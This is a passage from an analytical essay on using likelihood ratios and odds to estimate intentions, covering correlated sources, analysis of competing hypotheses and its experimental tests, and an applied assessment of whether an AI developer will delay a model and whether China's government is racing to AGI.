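| Public pledge | 1.3 | 1 to 2 | 7% to 12% |
| Exceptions | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 5% to 13% |
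| Insider account | 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 | 6% to 12% |
| Compute contracts | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 6% to 10% |

The starting figure affects the estimate most, so an hour spent finding more past cases would probably improve the estimate more than an hour spent arguing about the contracts. Setting all five inputs to their most favourable values gives 52%, and setting them to their least favourable values gives 1%. But the estimate would be that far off only if the analyst were wrong about all five inputs in the same direction.

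### Three witnesses to one meeting

Suppose three former employees separately tell reporters that, at a certain meeting, the leaders said they would not fall behind a rival. Circular reporting can lead someone to treat these accounts as independent by mistake, multiply by 0.7 three times (0.343 in total), and lower the estimate to about 4% instead of 8%.

The extra accounts still add some evidence. Suppose a recording of the meeting would justify a ratio of 0.6, but one witness's account justifies only 0.7 because the witness may have misheard. Three matching accounts make a mishearing less likely, so together they could bring the ratio close to 0.6, but no lower, because they can't be better evidence than the meeting itself. With a ratio near 0.6, the estimate would be about 7%.

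Tucker, in *From Unreliable Sources*, recommends tracing each report back, person by person, to where the information began before asking what it shows. Analysts can check whether the sources could have talked to one another. Sources who dislike each other are less likely to have coordinated, and differences in style and technical vocabulary also suggest separate origins. Many of the reports that Iraq had banned weapons came from the Iraqi opposition, which wanted a foreign invasion and would probably have made the same claims whether or not they were true. Tucker thinks tracing those reports back would have led analysts to political organisations in the West.

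If their origins are separate, even poor sources can be very good evidence together. In Tucker's example, two people who each say they are only guessing give the same seven-digit number. The chance of a coincidence is one in ten million, so once analysts have ruled out something like a well-known taxi number, they can be nearly sure that the two guesses have a common source. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence. If each person has an even chance of saying yes, it takes seven independent people to bring the chance that they all say yes by accident below 1%. So if two employees separately give the same hour at which a training run stopped, their agreement is better evidence than several employees agreeing that the leaders are worried.

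One person's account can prompt others to speak without influencing what they say. Investigators sometimes tell the members of a group sworn to secrecy that one of them has talked, but not what that person said. The others then feel free to speak, and their accounts remain independent. Coxon's colleagues were replying to his posts, so their accounts were not independent in the same way.

Pieces of evidence also overlap when they share a cause, as the three records of one company's expansion did. For the imaginary developer, the leaders' fear of one rival might explain both the exceptions in the policy and what the former employee heard. An analyst who has already counted the exceptions should ask how surprising the employee's account would be at a company known to have added them. If the answer changes the ratio from 0.7 to 0.85, the estimate becomes 10%.

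### Old assurances, warnings and doubtful reports

In the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders publicly said that their military aid to Cuba was only defensive. Zlotnick points out that even a trusting observer would not treat such an assurance as binding for ever, because governments reconsider. The ratio for a statement should therefore move towards 1 as the statement ages. A pledge with a ratio of 1.3 when the company made it might have a ratio of 1.1 two years later, under a new chief executive.

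Other statements influence the decision they seem to be evidence about. President Kennedy warned several times that year that the United States would take a grave view of Soviet missiles in Cuba, hoping that the warnings would stop the missiles. An analyst applying the rule mechanically might miss this effect and raise the odds of missiles, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were on their way. Zlotnick's remedy was to imagine that the odds were even before the warning and to ask what they would be after it. Those new odds can serve as the ratio. The same method works when a regulator threatens to fine any developer that launches a model above its own threshold. An analyst who thinks the threat would turn even odds of a delay into 3 to 2 should multiply the existing odds of a delay by 1.5.

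A report may also be false, so it helps to estimate separately how often the source would be wrong. Suppose an unnamed employee says that the board of the company in the example has voted to hold back the next model. Such a vote would be strong evidence, say 60% likely if the company is going to delay and 2% likely if it is not, a ratio of 30. But suppose the employee would report a real vote half the time, and would report one that never happened 5% of the time, perhaps after mishearing a rumour:

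- If the company is going to delay, the chance of hearing the report is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32%.
- If it is not, the chance is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 5.9%.

The ratio falls from 30 to about 5.4, and the estimate rises from 8% to 33%, compared with 73% for a confirmed vote. Occasional false alarms limit how strong a source's evidence can be. With this source, the ratio could never exceed 10 (0.5 ÷ 0.05), however dramatic the news.

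### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Most intelligence analysts do not multiply ratios. American and British manuals teach them analysis of competing hypotheses, the procedure that Richards Heuer designed to stop people from collecting support for a favourite explanation. The version that analysts now learn has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses, so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. List the significant evidence.
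3. Draw a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Work along each row, rating the item from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove any evidence that does not distinguish between the hypotheses.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
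7. Report the conclusions, including how likely the other hypotheses are.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be right or wrong.

For the imaginary developer, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Would delay whatever rivals do | Would delay only if rivals did | Has not decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Exceptions in the revised policy | −1 | +2 | 0 |
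| Insider account | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Compute contracts (removed at step 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The procedure favours the middle column. That seems sensible, and the table makes it easy for a colleague to see which rating to dispute. But the procedure does not give a probability, and its result would have been the same whether delays of this kind were common or almost unknown.

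Counting only the negative ratings can also favour a hypothesis with almost no evidence for it. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of one hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second ranks higher because its negative total is smaller. Small differences in how people use the scale can also reverse the result. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A, for a score of −5, and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. An analyst who readily gives −2 will score B at −6 and favour A. A stricter analyst will score B at −5, making a tie, and the strictest will score it at −3 and favour B.

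### Testing the procedure on analysts

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process". Mandel and colleagues found hardly any research to support such claims, so they tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in the method and then had to use it. The others worked however they liked and took the course after the experiment.

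All 50 analysts had to estimate how likely a captured man was to belong to each of four tribes in an imaginary region. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts knew 12 facts about the man, such as that he was under 40 and had a job. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent, the correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

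The analysts who used the procedure were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21, a difference small enough to be chance. Random guesses would have been wrong by 33. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other. The training made analysts much better at recognising which facts were useful, but it did not make their probabilities any more accurate.

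Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work from the same experiment. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the right tribe, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in either group. Only three trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the others, probably because the procedure has no place for base rates. Only five trained analysts followed the rule of counting only evidence against a hypothesis. The rest mostly counted evidence for and against, which is more sensible but not what the course taught. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) reports that its participants also apparently failed to apply the method properly.

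A defender of the procedure could object that the experiment supplied the four hypotheses, so it could not test whether the first step helps people think of explanations they would have missed. The objection is reasonable, since leaving an explanation off the list can be a worse mistake than adding up the evidence badly. The researchers reply that real problems are harder than this one, and that they see no reason why a method that failed on an easy problem would work on a hard one. The experiment was small and its participants were mostly inexperienced, but it is still a good reason to use the table for listing explanations and weeding out weak evidence, and to use odds for the final figure.

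Mandel and colleagues got much larger gains by correcting the answers afterwards. They changed each analyst's four figures by the smallest amounts that made them add up to 100%, so that 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each figure by the total did slightly better, at 13. When they also averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61% less than at the start. Averaging groups of three analysts gave most of the improvement that came from averaging all 50.

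Part of this improvement came about because averaging removes extreme answers, and averaging random numbers reduced the error by about as much. But averaging also made the real analysts better at putting the tribes in the right order, which it didn't do for the random numbers. Two or three friends could easily average their estimates about an AI company in the same way, provided that they write them down before talking. If they put the chance of a delay at 5%, 8% and 20%, the group's estimate is 11%.

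### Which sources move officials

People whose job is to judge intentions rarely calculate like this. Yarhi-Milo found, from 30,000 documents, that leaders relied on personal impressions and intelligence agencies on counts of weapons. For example, on 9 March 1939 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, still believed that Hitler was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman. German troops marched into Czechoslovakia six days later. Britain's military chiefs, who were tracking German rearmament, had estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

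Officials also disagreed about what costly actions meant. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, never came to see the Soviet Union as expansionist, even after it invaded Afghanistan. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, never stopped seeing it as expansionist, whatever concessions Mikhail Gorbachev made. Both men treated almost every new piece of evidence as having a likelihood ratio of 1.

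The American estimates of Soviet power also involved circular reasoning, according to Yarhi-Milo. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet weapons, and then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates. Someone who studies AI companies could easily do the same by assuming that a company is racing, guessing from this that its new data centre holds the latest chips, and then citing the chips as evidence that it is racing.

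Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, measured how strongly different sources influenced one government. They collected over 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin. State Department cables recorded what Soviet officials said in private, and translated broadcasts and press reports recorded what they said in public. Internal White House papers showed how worried American officials were. Katagiri and Min classified several hundred passages from each collection by hand, based on whether they expressed a Soviet willingness to use force or a perception of it, and trained software to classify the rest. They also listed 91 hostile acts reported in The New York Times, mostly cases where military convoys were stopped or detained. Then they compared the weekly totals.

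One more hostile act in a week eventually raised the number of worried White House papers by 12% to 16%. A private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 5% to 8%, and a public threat had no measurable effect. This contradicts the theory that public threats carry more weight because they make it harder for the speaker to back down. Katagiri and Min think public statements carry less weight because there are so many of them and they address several audiences at once.

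The method relies on worries rising in the same week as threats or soon afterwards, but some other event might have caused both. White House staff also read the cables, so a private threat could appear in their papers just because someone had copied it from a cable.

Both studies measure how much different signals influenced governments, not how accurately those signals revealed intentions. To test accuracy, Yarhi-Milo would first have had to establish what the German and Soviet leaders intended. Katagiri and Min show that the White House reacted most to Soviet actions, but not that actions were the best guide to Soviet plans. In one case, the White House's indifference to public threats would have served it well. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, and by the following May he had withdrawn the demand. This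 one case can't show that public threats are generally empty.

Outsiders can use these findings to check themselves. Suppose someone puts the chance of a delay at 8%, then raises it to 30% after watching a moving interview with the chief executive. That change is justified only if a chief executive who meant to delay would be nearly five times as likely to give that interview as one who did not. If not, the interview was vivid but not especially informative. An analyst who counts chips can do the same check when a new satellite image suddenly changes their mind.

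### Stating the result

Zlotnick noted that phrases such as "very likely" and "possibly" leave analysts open to the charge of behaving like an oracle whose prophecies cover every outcome. A number is easier to check, but it needs two companions. One is the analyst's confidence, meaning how solid the inputs are. The chance that a fair coin will land heads is 50% with high confidence, because studying the coin for another week would not change it. The chance that an unfamiliar company will keep a promise might also be 50%, but one good document could move it a long way. The other is a list of what would change the estimate. For the imaginary developer, the whole statement might read:

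> There is about an 8% chance that, before 5 December 2027, the company will delay a more capable model for at least 30 days because the model crossed the company's own threshold, while a close rival carries on. Confidence is low because the starting figure rests on very few cases, and reasonable starting figures give estimates from 4% to 20%. The estimate would rise to about 27% if an outside evaluator confirmed that the company had already held back a smaller model for this reason, and fall to about 3% if the company removed the threshold from its policy.

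The last two figures come from ratios of 4 and 0.3, which the analyst chose in advance to guard against explaining the news away.

The estimate should also fall as time passes without a delay. If the 8% chance is spread evenly over the year, it should be about 4% after six months without one. People who publish a forecast and never return to it will miss this change.

One outcome can't show whether 8% was a good estimate, but a record of many forecasts and their outcomes can show whether an analyst is too bold or too cautious. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier research in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious, and moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the error.

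## Applying the method to a state: does China's government plan to race to AGI?

The same steps work for a government, but the evidence is thinner. China's top leaders decide in private, their subordinates almost never talk to foreign reporters, and competent translators differ on how to translate a key phrase in the official documents. Many people are confident of the answer anyway. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who both study AI governance, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI".

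Here, racing means that the central leadership has decided China must reach AGI before the United States, treats this as urgent, and is concentrating money and chips on it. A government that isn't racing might still be exploring, or paying for research that could lead to AGI one day. Or it might only want chatbots in every factory and hospital. Beijing certainly wants that, and much of the evidence people cite for a race shows only that it does.

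### Whose plan it would be

Only the Politburo and the State Council could commit the whole country to a race. Ministries turn the leaders' instructions into funded projects, so ministry spending is a fair guide to what officials think the leaders meant.

Local governments compete for companies and for Beijing's approval. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) lists several of their programmes, including Anhui province's three-year action plan for "general AI", an Inner Mongolia competition that drew more than 120 companies, and a Shanghai notice dividing the field into five branches. But ChinaTalk found that the details of such plans mostly concerned healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments,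 that local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard to demand. Officials competing in this way would put a fashionable term in a plan whether or not the leadership was racing, so the local plans have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The city of Beijing deserves more attention because many of the leading laboratories are there. According to Fynn Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the city planned in 2023 to pool and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre for teams building large models. It also wanted research on "intent alignment", a term familiar from Western AI safety work. So some city officials were, at least in writing, thinking along the same lines as OpenAI.

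A company founder's remarks are evidence about the state only if the state pays for the founder's plan or orders others to follow it.

### One phrase and its translations

The disputed phrase, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two mean "general-purpose" or "in common use", and a Chinese engineer might use them to describe a part that fits many machines. Heide adds a third translation, "general artificial intelligence", and notes that the choice depends on context.

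The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed mathematical models and theory for 通用人工智能 among its research topics. Researchers at CSET took this as an announcement that China intended to build AGI. Heide observes that the 2017 plan and later documents rarely mention general systems. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) judged that in 2017 the Chinese phrase could safely be read as "general-purpose AI".

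The Politburo first used the phrase in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. According to Heide's translation of its official summary, "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence", and also to building an innovation ecosystem and preventing risks.

State media usually explain such announcements afterwards, and their explanations are the closest thing to official definitions. A couple of months later, an opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, referred to the Politburo meeting and contrasted "specialised" AI with 通用人工智能. According to ChinaTalk, the writer meant systems that can do several kinds of task, not systems that are smarter than people, and described them as being at an early stage. The state-run *Economic Daily*, however, defined the phrase as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity,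 and learning capability", which is closer to AGI. The *People's Daily* has more authority, but an opinion article there has less than a Politburo document, so the two definitions don't settle whether the Politburo meant AGI.

Executives can be clearer about what they mean by AGI. In autumn 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and said AI would go on to surpass people and improve itself, according to a newsletter reproduced on Personal Learnings. In the Chinese text he used the English letters "AGI". A speaker who uses the English abbreviation probably means the stronger sense of the term, but official documents seldom use it.

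### "Exploring pathways" in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing for DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The AGI question depends on one clause. In Euclera's translation, the planners promise to encourage work on AI agents, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and other technologies, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". In the next sentence they promise to coordinate general-purpose language models with models for particular industries.

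Two contributors to the same DigiChina collection translated the clause differently. Paul Triolo wrote "artificial general intelligence", while Johanna Costigan wrote "general-purpose AI" and thought the term referred to the range of uses, not to human-like intelligence.

The surrounding text supports Triolo's reading. ChinaTalk pointed out in 2026 that the planners treat 通用人工智能 and general-purpose models separately. The verb "explore" also supports his reading, because by 2026 Chinese companies were selling chatbots that could handle many kinds of task, and officials had no need to explore pathways towards them. The phrase probably refers to something that does not exist yet.

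The 15th Five-Year Plan's clause on AGI is cautious. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but suggests that the word "exploring" may reflect doubt that making current models bigger is the only route, or reluctance to tie national strategy to a contested idea. Costigan noted that the government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention AGI, and inferred that officials see it as a longer-term goal.

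The same plan shows how Chinese officials write when they consider something urgent. When they discuss dependence on foreign technology, they call for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in fields including chips. Comparing the two passages is more informative than reading the AGI clause alone, because the same people approved both for the same occasion. CIA analysts who read Soviet and Chinese newspapers compared anniversary articles for much the same reason.

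### Money and chips

After the Politburo meeting in 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, together with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. ChinaTalk reports that the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Either the ministry did not think the Politburo had ordered a race, or it had not been given the money for one.

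The larger sums are also hard to connect to AGI. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for the whole AI industry, including robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. Alibaba then promised 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) over three years for cloud and AI hardware. Together these average about $45 billion a year. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, about 14 times as much. Triolo adds that Chinese bank loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, but that total covers technology of every kind.

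China probably could have built a few very large clusters. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but says they were scattered across small sites, many of them underused. This may change under the 2026 plan. Officials want a national network that sends computing work to underused data centres, and they will study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" clusters.

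The network spreads many customers' jobs over many sites, which saves money. A race would require a different kind of pooling, because training one huge model normally needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together. Schaefer reads the network as an attempt to get more out of hardware that China already has. The cluster studies are better evidence of interest in AGI, although a feasibility study costs little and may end in a decision not to build.

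China's purchases of foreign chips are a more useful test. Brookings reports that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chipmakers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence but that there had been a "paucity of orders". Bessent had a reason to play down Chinese demand, because Nvidia was in the middle of a scandal over China, but his statement fits Brookings' earlier account.

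A government that expected AGI within two or three years and was determined to get there first would want every good chip it could buy, because limiting imports delays its own laboratories. Beijing's limits on chip imports make more sense if its main goal is to stop depending on America over the next decade. They don't rule out a slow race, in which Beijing expects AGI to take long enough for Chinese chips to catch up. Chinese companies may also have found other ways to get computing power. In the same week, Washington tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent it.

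### What 850 papers show

William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and three colleagues at CSET tried to establish in 2023 whether Chinese scientists were working towards AGI. They listed a dozen topics they considered relevant, such as reasoning, memory, emotion and robot navigation. They searched for papers in Chinese and English, followed up promising authors, and kept the papers that experts judged relevant, which came to 850 papers from 2018 to 2022 by more than 2,000 authors. Five closely connected institutions in Beijing accounted for about 70% of the papers.

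An earlier CSET study identified 20 Chinese organisations that publicly said they were working on AGI. Seventeen of them appeared in the new collection. They averaged about 25 papers each, compared with about four across all the Chinese institutions. So the organisations that talked about AGI were also doing related research. Hannas and his colleagues concluded that the effort was "genuine and should be taken seriously".

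The study can't show how large the effort was, because the researchers deliberately discarded thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars and did not run the same search on another country. Canadian scientists also publish on reasoning, memory and robot navigation, and a similar search might find hundreds of their papers without anyone concluding that Canada's government planned to race to AGI.

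Papers also show researchers' interests rather than the state's decisions. Scientists choose many of their own topics, follow foreign fashions and describe their work in terms that may win grants. The Chinese state did pay for some of this research, but Hannas and his colleagues counted state funding in a paper's favour when deciding which authors to follow up, so they would have found more state-funded work than a neutral search. CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* makes the stronger claim that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". That claim relies on the 2017 plan, and therefore on the disputed translation.

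The researchers acknowledged that countries do not usually publish strategic research, that outsiders could not reproduce their choice of papers, and that large language models were not their focus. The collection therefore mainly covers approaches other than language models, which most of the leading companies have bet on since 2022. It may still be relevant to China. According to a later CSET report, from December 2025, China is supporting embodied AI both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. If so, some spending on robots that looks purely industrial may also be meant to advance AGI.

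The study of papers is good evidence of exploration. So is the central authorities' decision in October 2022 to make the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence host of a national key laboratory for general AI. Neither is much evidence of a race. A country that was racing would almost certainly have scientists working on these topics, but so would most large countries that were not racing. The likelihood ratio is perhaps 1.1.

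### Founders who talk and officials who don't

Several Chinese founders say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's best AI is far from AGI, and *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, by the blogger afraw, describes a "faith gap" among Chinese technologists, who constantly use the buzzword without believing in it.

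Liang's aim is more believable than most because his company's parent, a hedge fund, pays for the work and he has no outside investors to impress. It is not clear that the state adopted this aim. Premier Li Qiang met Liang in early 2025 to discuss the government's work report, but the finished report promoted applications of AI, including AI phones and computers. ChinaTalk inferred that if Liang had asked for a push towards AGI, he had failed, but nobody outside the meeting knows what he asked for.

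No Chinese official has done what Jacob Coxon or David Robinson did in America. The nearest thing to insider testimony is a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's debate. The commenter had attended Track II dialogues on AI, which are unofficial meetings between experts from different countries, and had met more sceptics than believers there. The commenter rightly called this "hardly dispositive", since Chinese participants may know what foreigners would like to hear and are seldom the people who decide. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also found that most influential policy advisers in China did not think AGI was imminent, but a leader can ignore advisers.

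The lack of insiders should make an outsider less confident in the estimate without moving it much. Suppose that if Chinese leaders had secretly ordered a race, there would be only a 5% chance of an insider revealing it within a year. A year of silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and would lower a 10% estimate only to about 9.5%. In the United States, where thousands of staff might talk to reporters, the chance of a leak might be 70%, and the same silence would lower the estimate to about 3%.

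The Soviet germ weapons programme operated behind civilian laboratories for more than a decade before Vladimir Pasechnik described it, which is a reason for caution about inferring a state's plans from public documents. A cluster large enough for a race would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory because it would use as much electricity as a city, but its purpose would be easier to hide than the cluster itself. Military procurement notices wouldn't reveal much about that purpose, since they leave out classified work.

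Authoritative journals partly make up for the lack of witnesses. In mid-November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The warning weakens the sceptics' argument that nobody senior in Beijing takes very powerful AI seriously. But someone who fears an intelligence explosion might want to win, slow down or make a deal, so the warning isn't evidence of a race, though the journal did not call for slowing down.

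### Three readings of the same record

In its staged debate of early 2025, ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, finding no moonshot project, no central pooling of resources and no clear sign that senior officials expected AGI soon. Most of this evidence was records of action, and most of it has held up. ChinaTalk was watching for two signs of change, centralised resources and a new official tone. By late 2026 the cluster studies had shown slight movement on the first, and the new clause in the Five-Year Plan had shown slight movement on the second. ChinaTalk's 2026 article accepted that AGI had become a distinct goal but described its pursuit as a bottom-up movement, not a Manhattan Project.

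The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has gone from an implicit aim of Beijing's to an explicit one, and that Beijing pursues AI research and adoption together. In its view, useful products bring in money and political support for research that could lead to AGI. Jamestown is right that sceptics often treat research and adoption as alternatives. A government could want both widespread AI use and AGI, so the "AI+" programme, which promotes AI across the economy, is weak evidence against a race.

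But Jamestown uses a very loose standard for evidence that the government is pursuing AGI. In June 2025, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models" with models for particular industries. Jamestown concluded that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". The ministry's term, 通用大模型, is the ordinary name for models like those behind chatbots, so a ministry with no interest in AGI would have used it too.

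Jamestown also relies on Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, which it translates as a call to "seize the decisive opportunity". The Chinese phrase, 占领先机, means getting an early lead, and nothing in it corresponds to "decisive". The official headline, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), includes an instruction to be "strongly oriented toward" applications. The full Chinese text partly supports Jamestown's reading, because Xi also called for the "new national system", under which the state mobilises institutions and companies together. But in the Chinese summary, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, the targets of the call to concentrate forces are high-end chips and basic software.

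Brookings argues in its 2026 commentary that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and AI in physical products, and that they discuss AGI less than American companies do. It attributes this partly to American chip controls and partly to government policy. If the controls were the main reason, China might be like the opportunistic states that Yarhi-Milo describes, which hold back only until their chances improve. But Beijing's limits on H200 imports, which turned down some chips it could have had, suggest that policy matters too.

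Jamestown makes a good case that Beijing is exploring AGI, and ChinaTalk and Brookings make a good case that it isn't racing to build it. Much of their disagreement comes from using "AGI strategy" to mean both exploring and racing.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Trump said the two countries would create "joint guardrails". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions, and jacquesthibs found China's own record of the meeting short and lacking in detail.

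Bessent first said the agreement meant that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow an AI system to make thousands of smaller decisions. Without a text, outsiders can't tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he accepted either. Bessent had also just returned from a trip and was presenting the agreement as one of its main achievements.

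Even a signed agreement on these lines would be weak evidence about a government's AGI plans, because a government could keep a human in charge of every missile while training the largest AI model in the world. A government could easily make this promise whether or not it planned to race, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Written limits on training, with inspections, would be much stronger evidence.

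### An American commission seen from Beijing

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project" to reach AGI. A Chinese analyst judging American intentions from public documents would see a body with an official name proposing a project named after a secret state programme to build a weapon. The analyst would also see American executives writing essays about reaching AGI before China does, and four companies planning to spend $650 billion in a year. In September 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The analyst could easily conclude that Washington has a state plan to build a superintelligent weapon.

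Each step would be wrong about who was acting or what the words meant. The commission can only recommend. The companies are spending their own and their investors' money, and compete with one another for chips. The new term covers all AI, including office software, so it is even less informative than 通用人工智能. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, the Trump administration at first seemed more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor.

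Some Chinese writers have come close to this reading. A summary of Di Dongsheng's *China's AI Strategy* says Di sees America as pursuing AI like a quest for divine enlightenment, while China follows a practical path. That description fits some American executives but not most of the federal government. Others have been more careful. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the scholar Jiang Yuhao treated "super intelligence" as a change of name that would not solve AI's economic problems.

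The imaginary analyst would be right that some Americans are racing but wrong about who, and this mistake would lead to wrong predictions. The analyst might expect Washington to pool the companies' chips, or think that one promise from the president could end the race.

Americans make a similar mistake when they treat a provincial action plan or a scientist's article as Beijing's decision. The comparison isn't exact, because China's leaders have more power over companies than an American president has, and a Five-Year Plan commits the government in a way that the commission's report does not. A closer Chinese equivalent of the commission would be a panel of scholars urging the State Council to build a national AGI project.

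Such misreadings can also reinforce one another. Trivium reports that an article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, explained the "extraordinary measures" in the Five-Year Plan by pointing to American chip subsidies and to "Project Genesis", an American programme for AI in science. An American who cites the Chinese measures as proof of a race may be citing a response to American policy.

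### An estimate and what would change it

Chinese leaders name many technologies as national priorities but concentrate resources on few of them. Nobody seems to have counted how many, so the starting probability of 15% that the government plans to race to AGI is a guess, and it may be too high. The ratios below are also guesses.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds | Probability of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
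| Starting figure | | 0.176 | 15% |
| AGI appears as a separate item in the 2026 plan | 1.5 | 0.265 | 21% |
| Officials only "explore" it, and leave it out of the annual report | 0.6 | 0.159 | 14% |
| Officials will study ultra-large clusters | 1.3 | 0.206 | 17% |
| Chips are scattered, and Beijing limits H200 imports | 0.4 | 0.083 | 8% |
| Xi promotes open-source AI | 0.8 | 0.066 | 6% |

The last row comes from Xi's speech at a July 2026 conference in Shanghai, reported in AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). A leader who expected AGI soon and wanted China to have it first would have some reason to stop companies from giving away their best models. The effect is small because open models also win foreign users, and Beijing could change the policy later. The table leaves out the research papers, the founders' remarks and the Shenzhen talks because their ratios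 are close to 1.

The method gives a 6% chance that China's central leadership is racing to AGI as of December 2026. Starting figures from 5% to 30% give results from 2% to 14%. Confidence is low because nobody from inside the leadership has spoken. The chance that Beijing is exploring AGI is much higher, perhaps 85%.

The estimate also gives a rough chance that Beijing will approve a chip-pooling programme aimed at AGI by 31 December 2027 if American limits on chip exports remain. If a leadership that is already racing has an even chance of approving one by then, this adds 3 percentage points. A 3% chance that a leadership not yet racing changes its mind in time adds about 3 more, so the total is again about 6%. If Beijing kept half of such programmes secret, the chance that outsiders would see one by the deadline would be only about 3%, so the absence of an announcement would not settle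 whether Beijing had approved one.

Several events would move the 6% estimate of a race:

- **The State Council orders companies to pool chips for one training project.** With a ratio of 10, this would raise the estimate to about 40%. Sharing spare capacity through the national network would not count.
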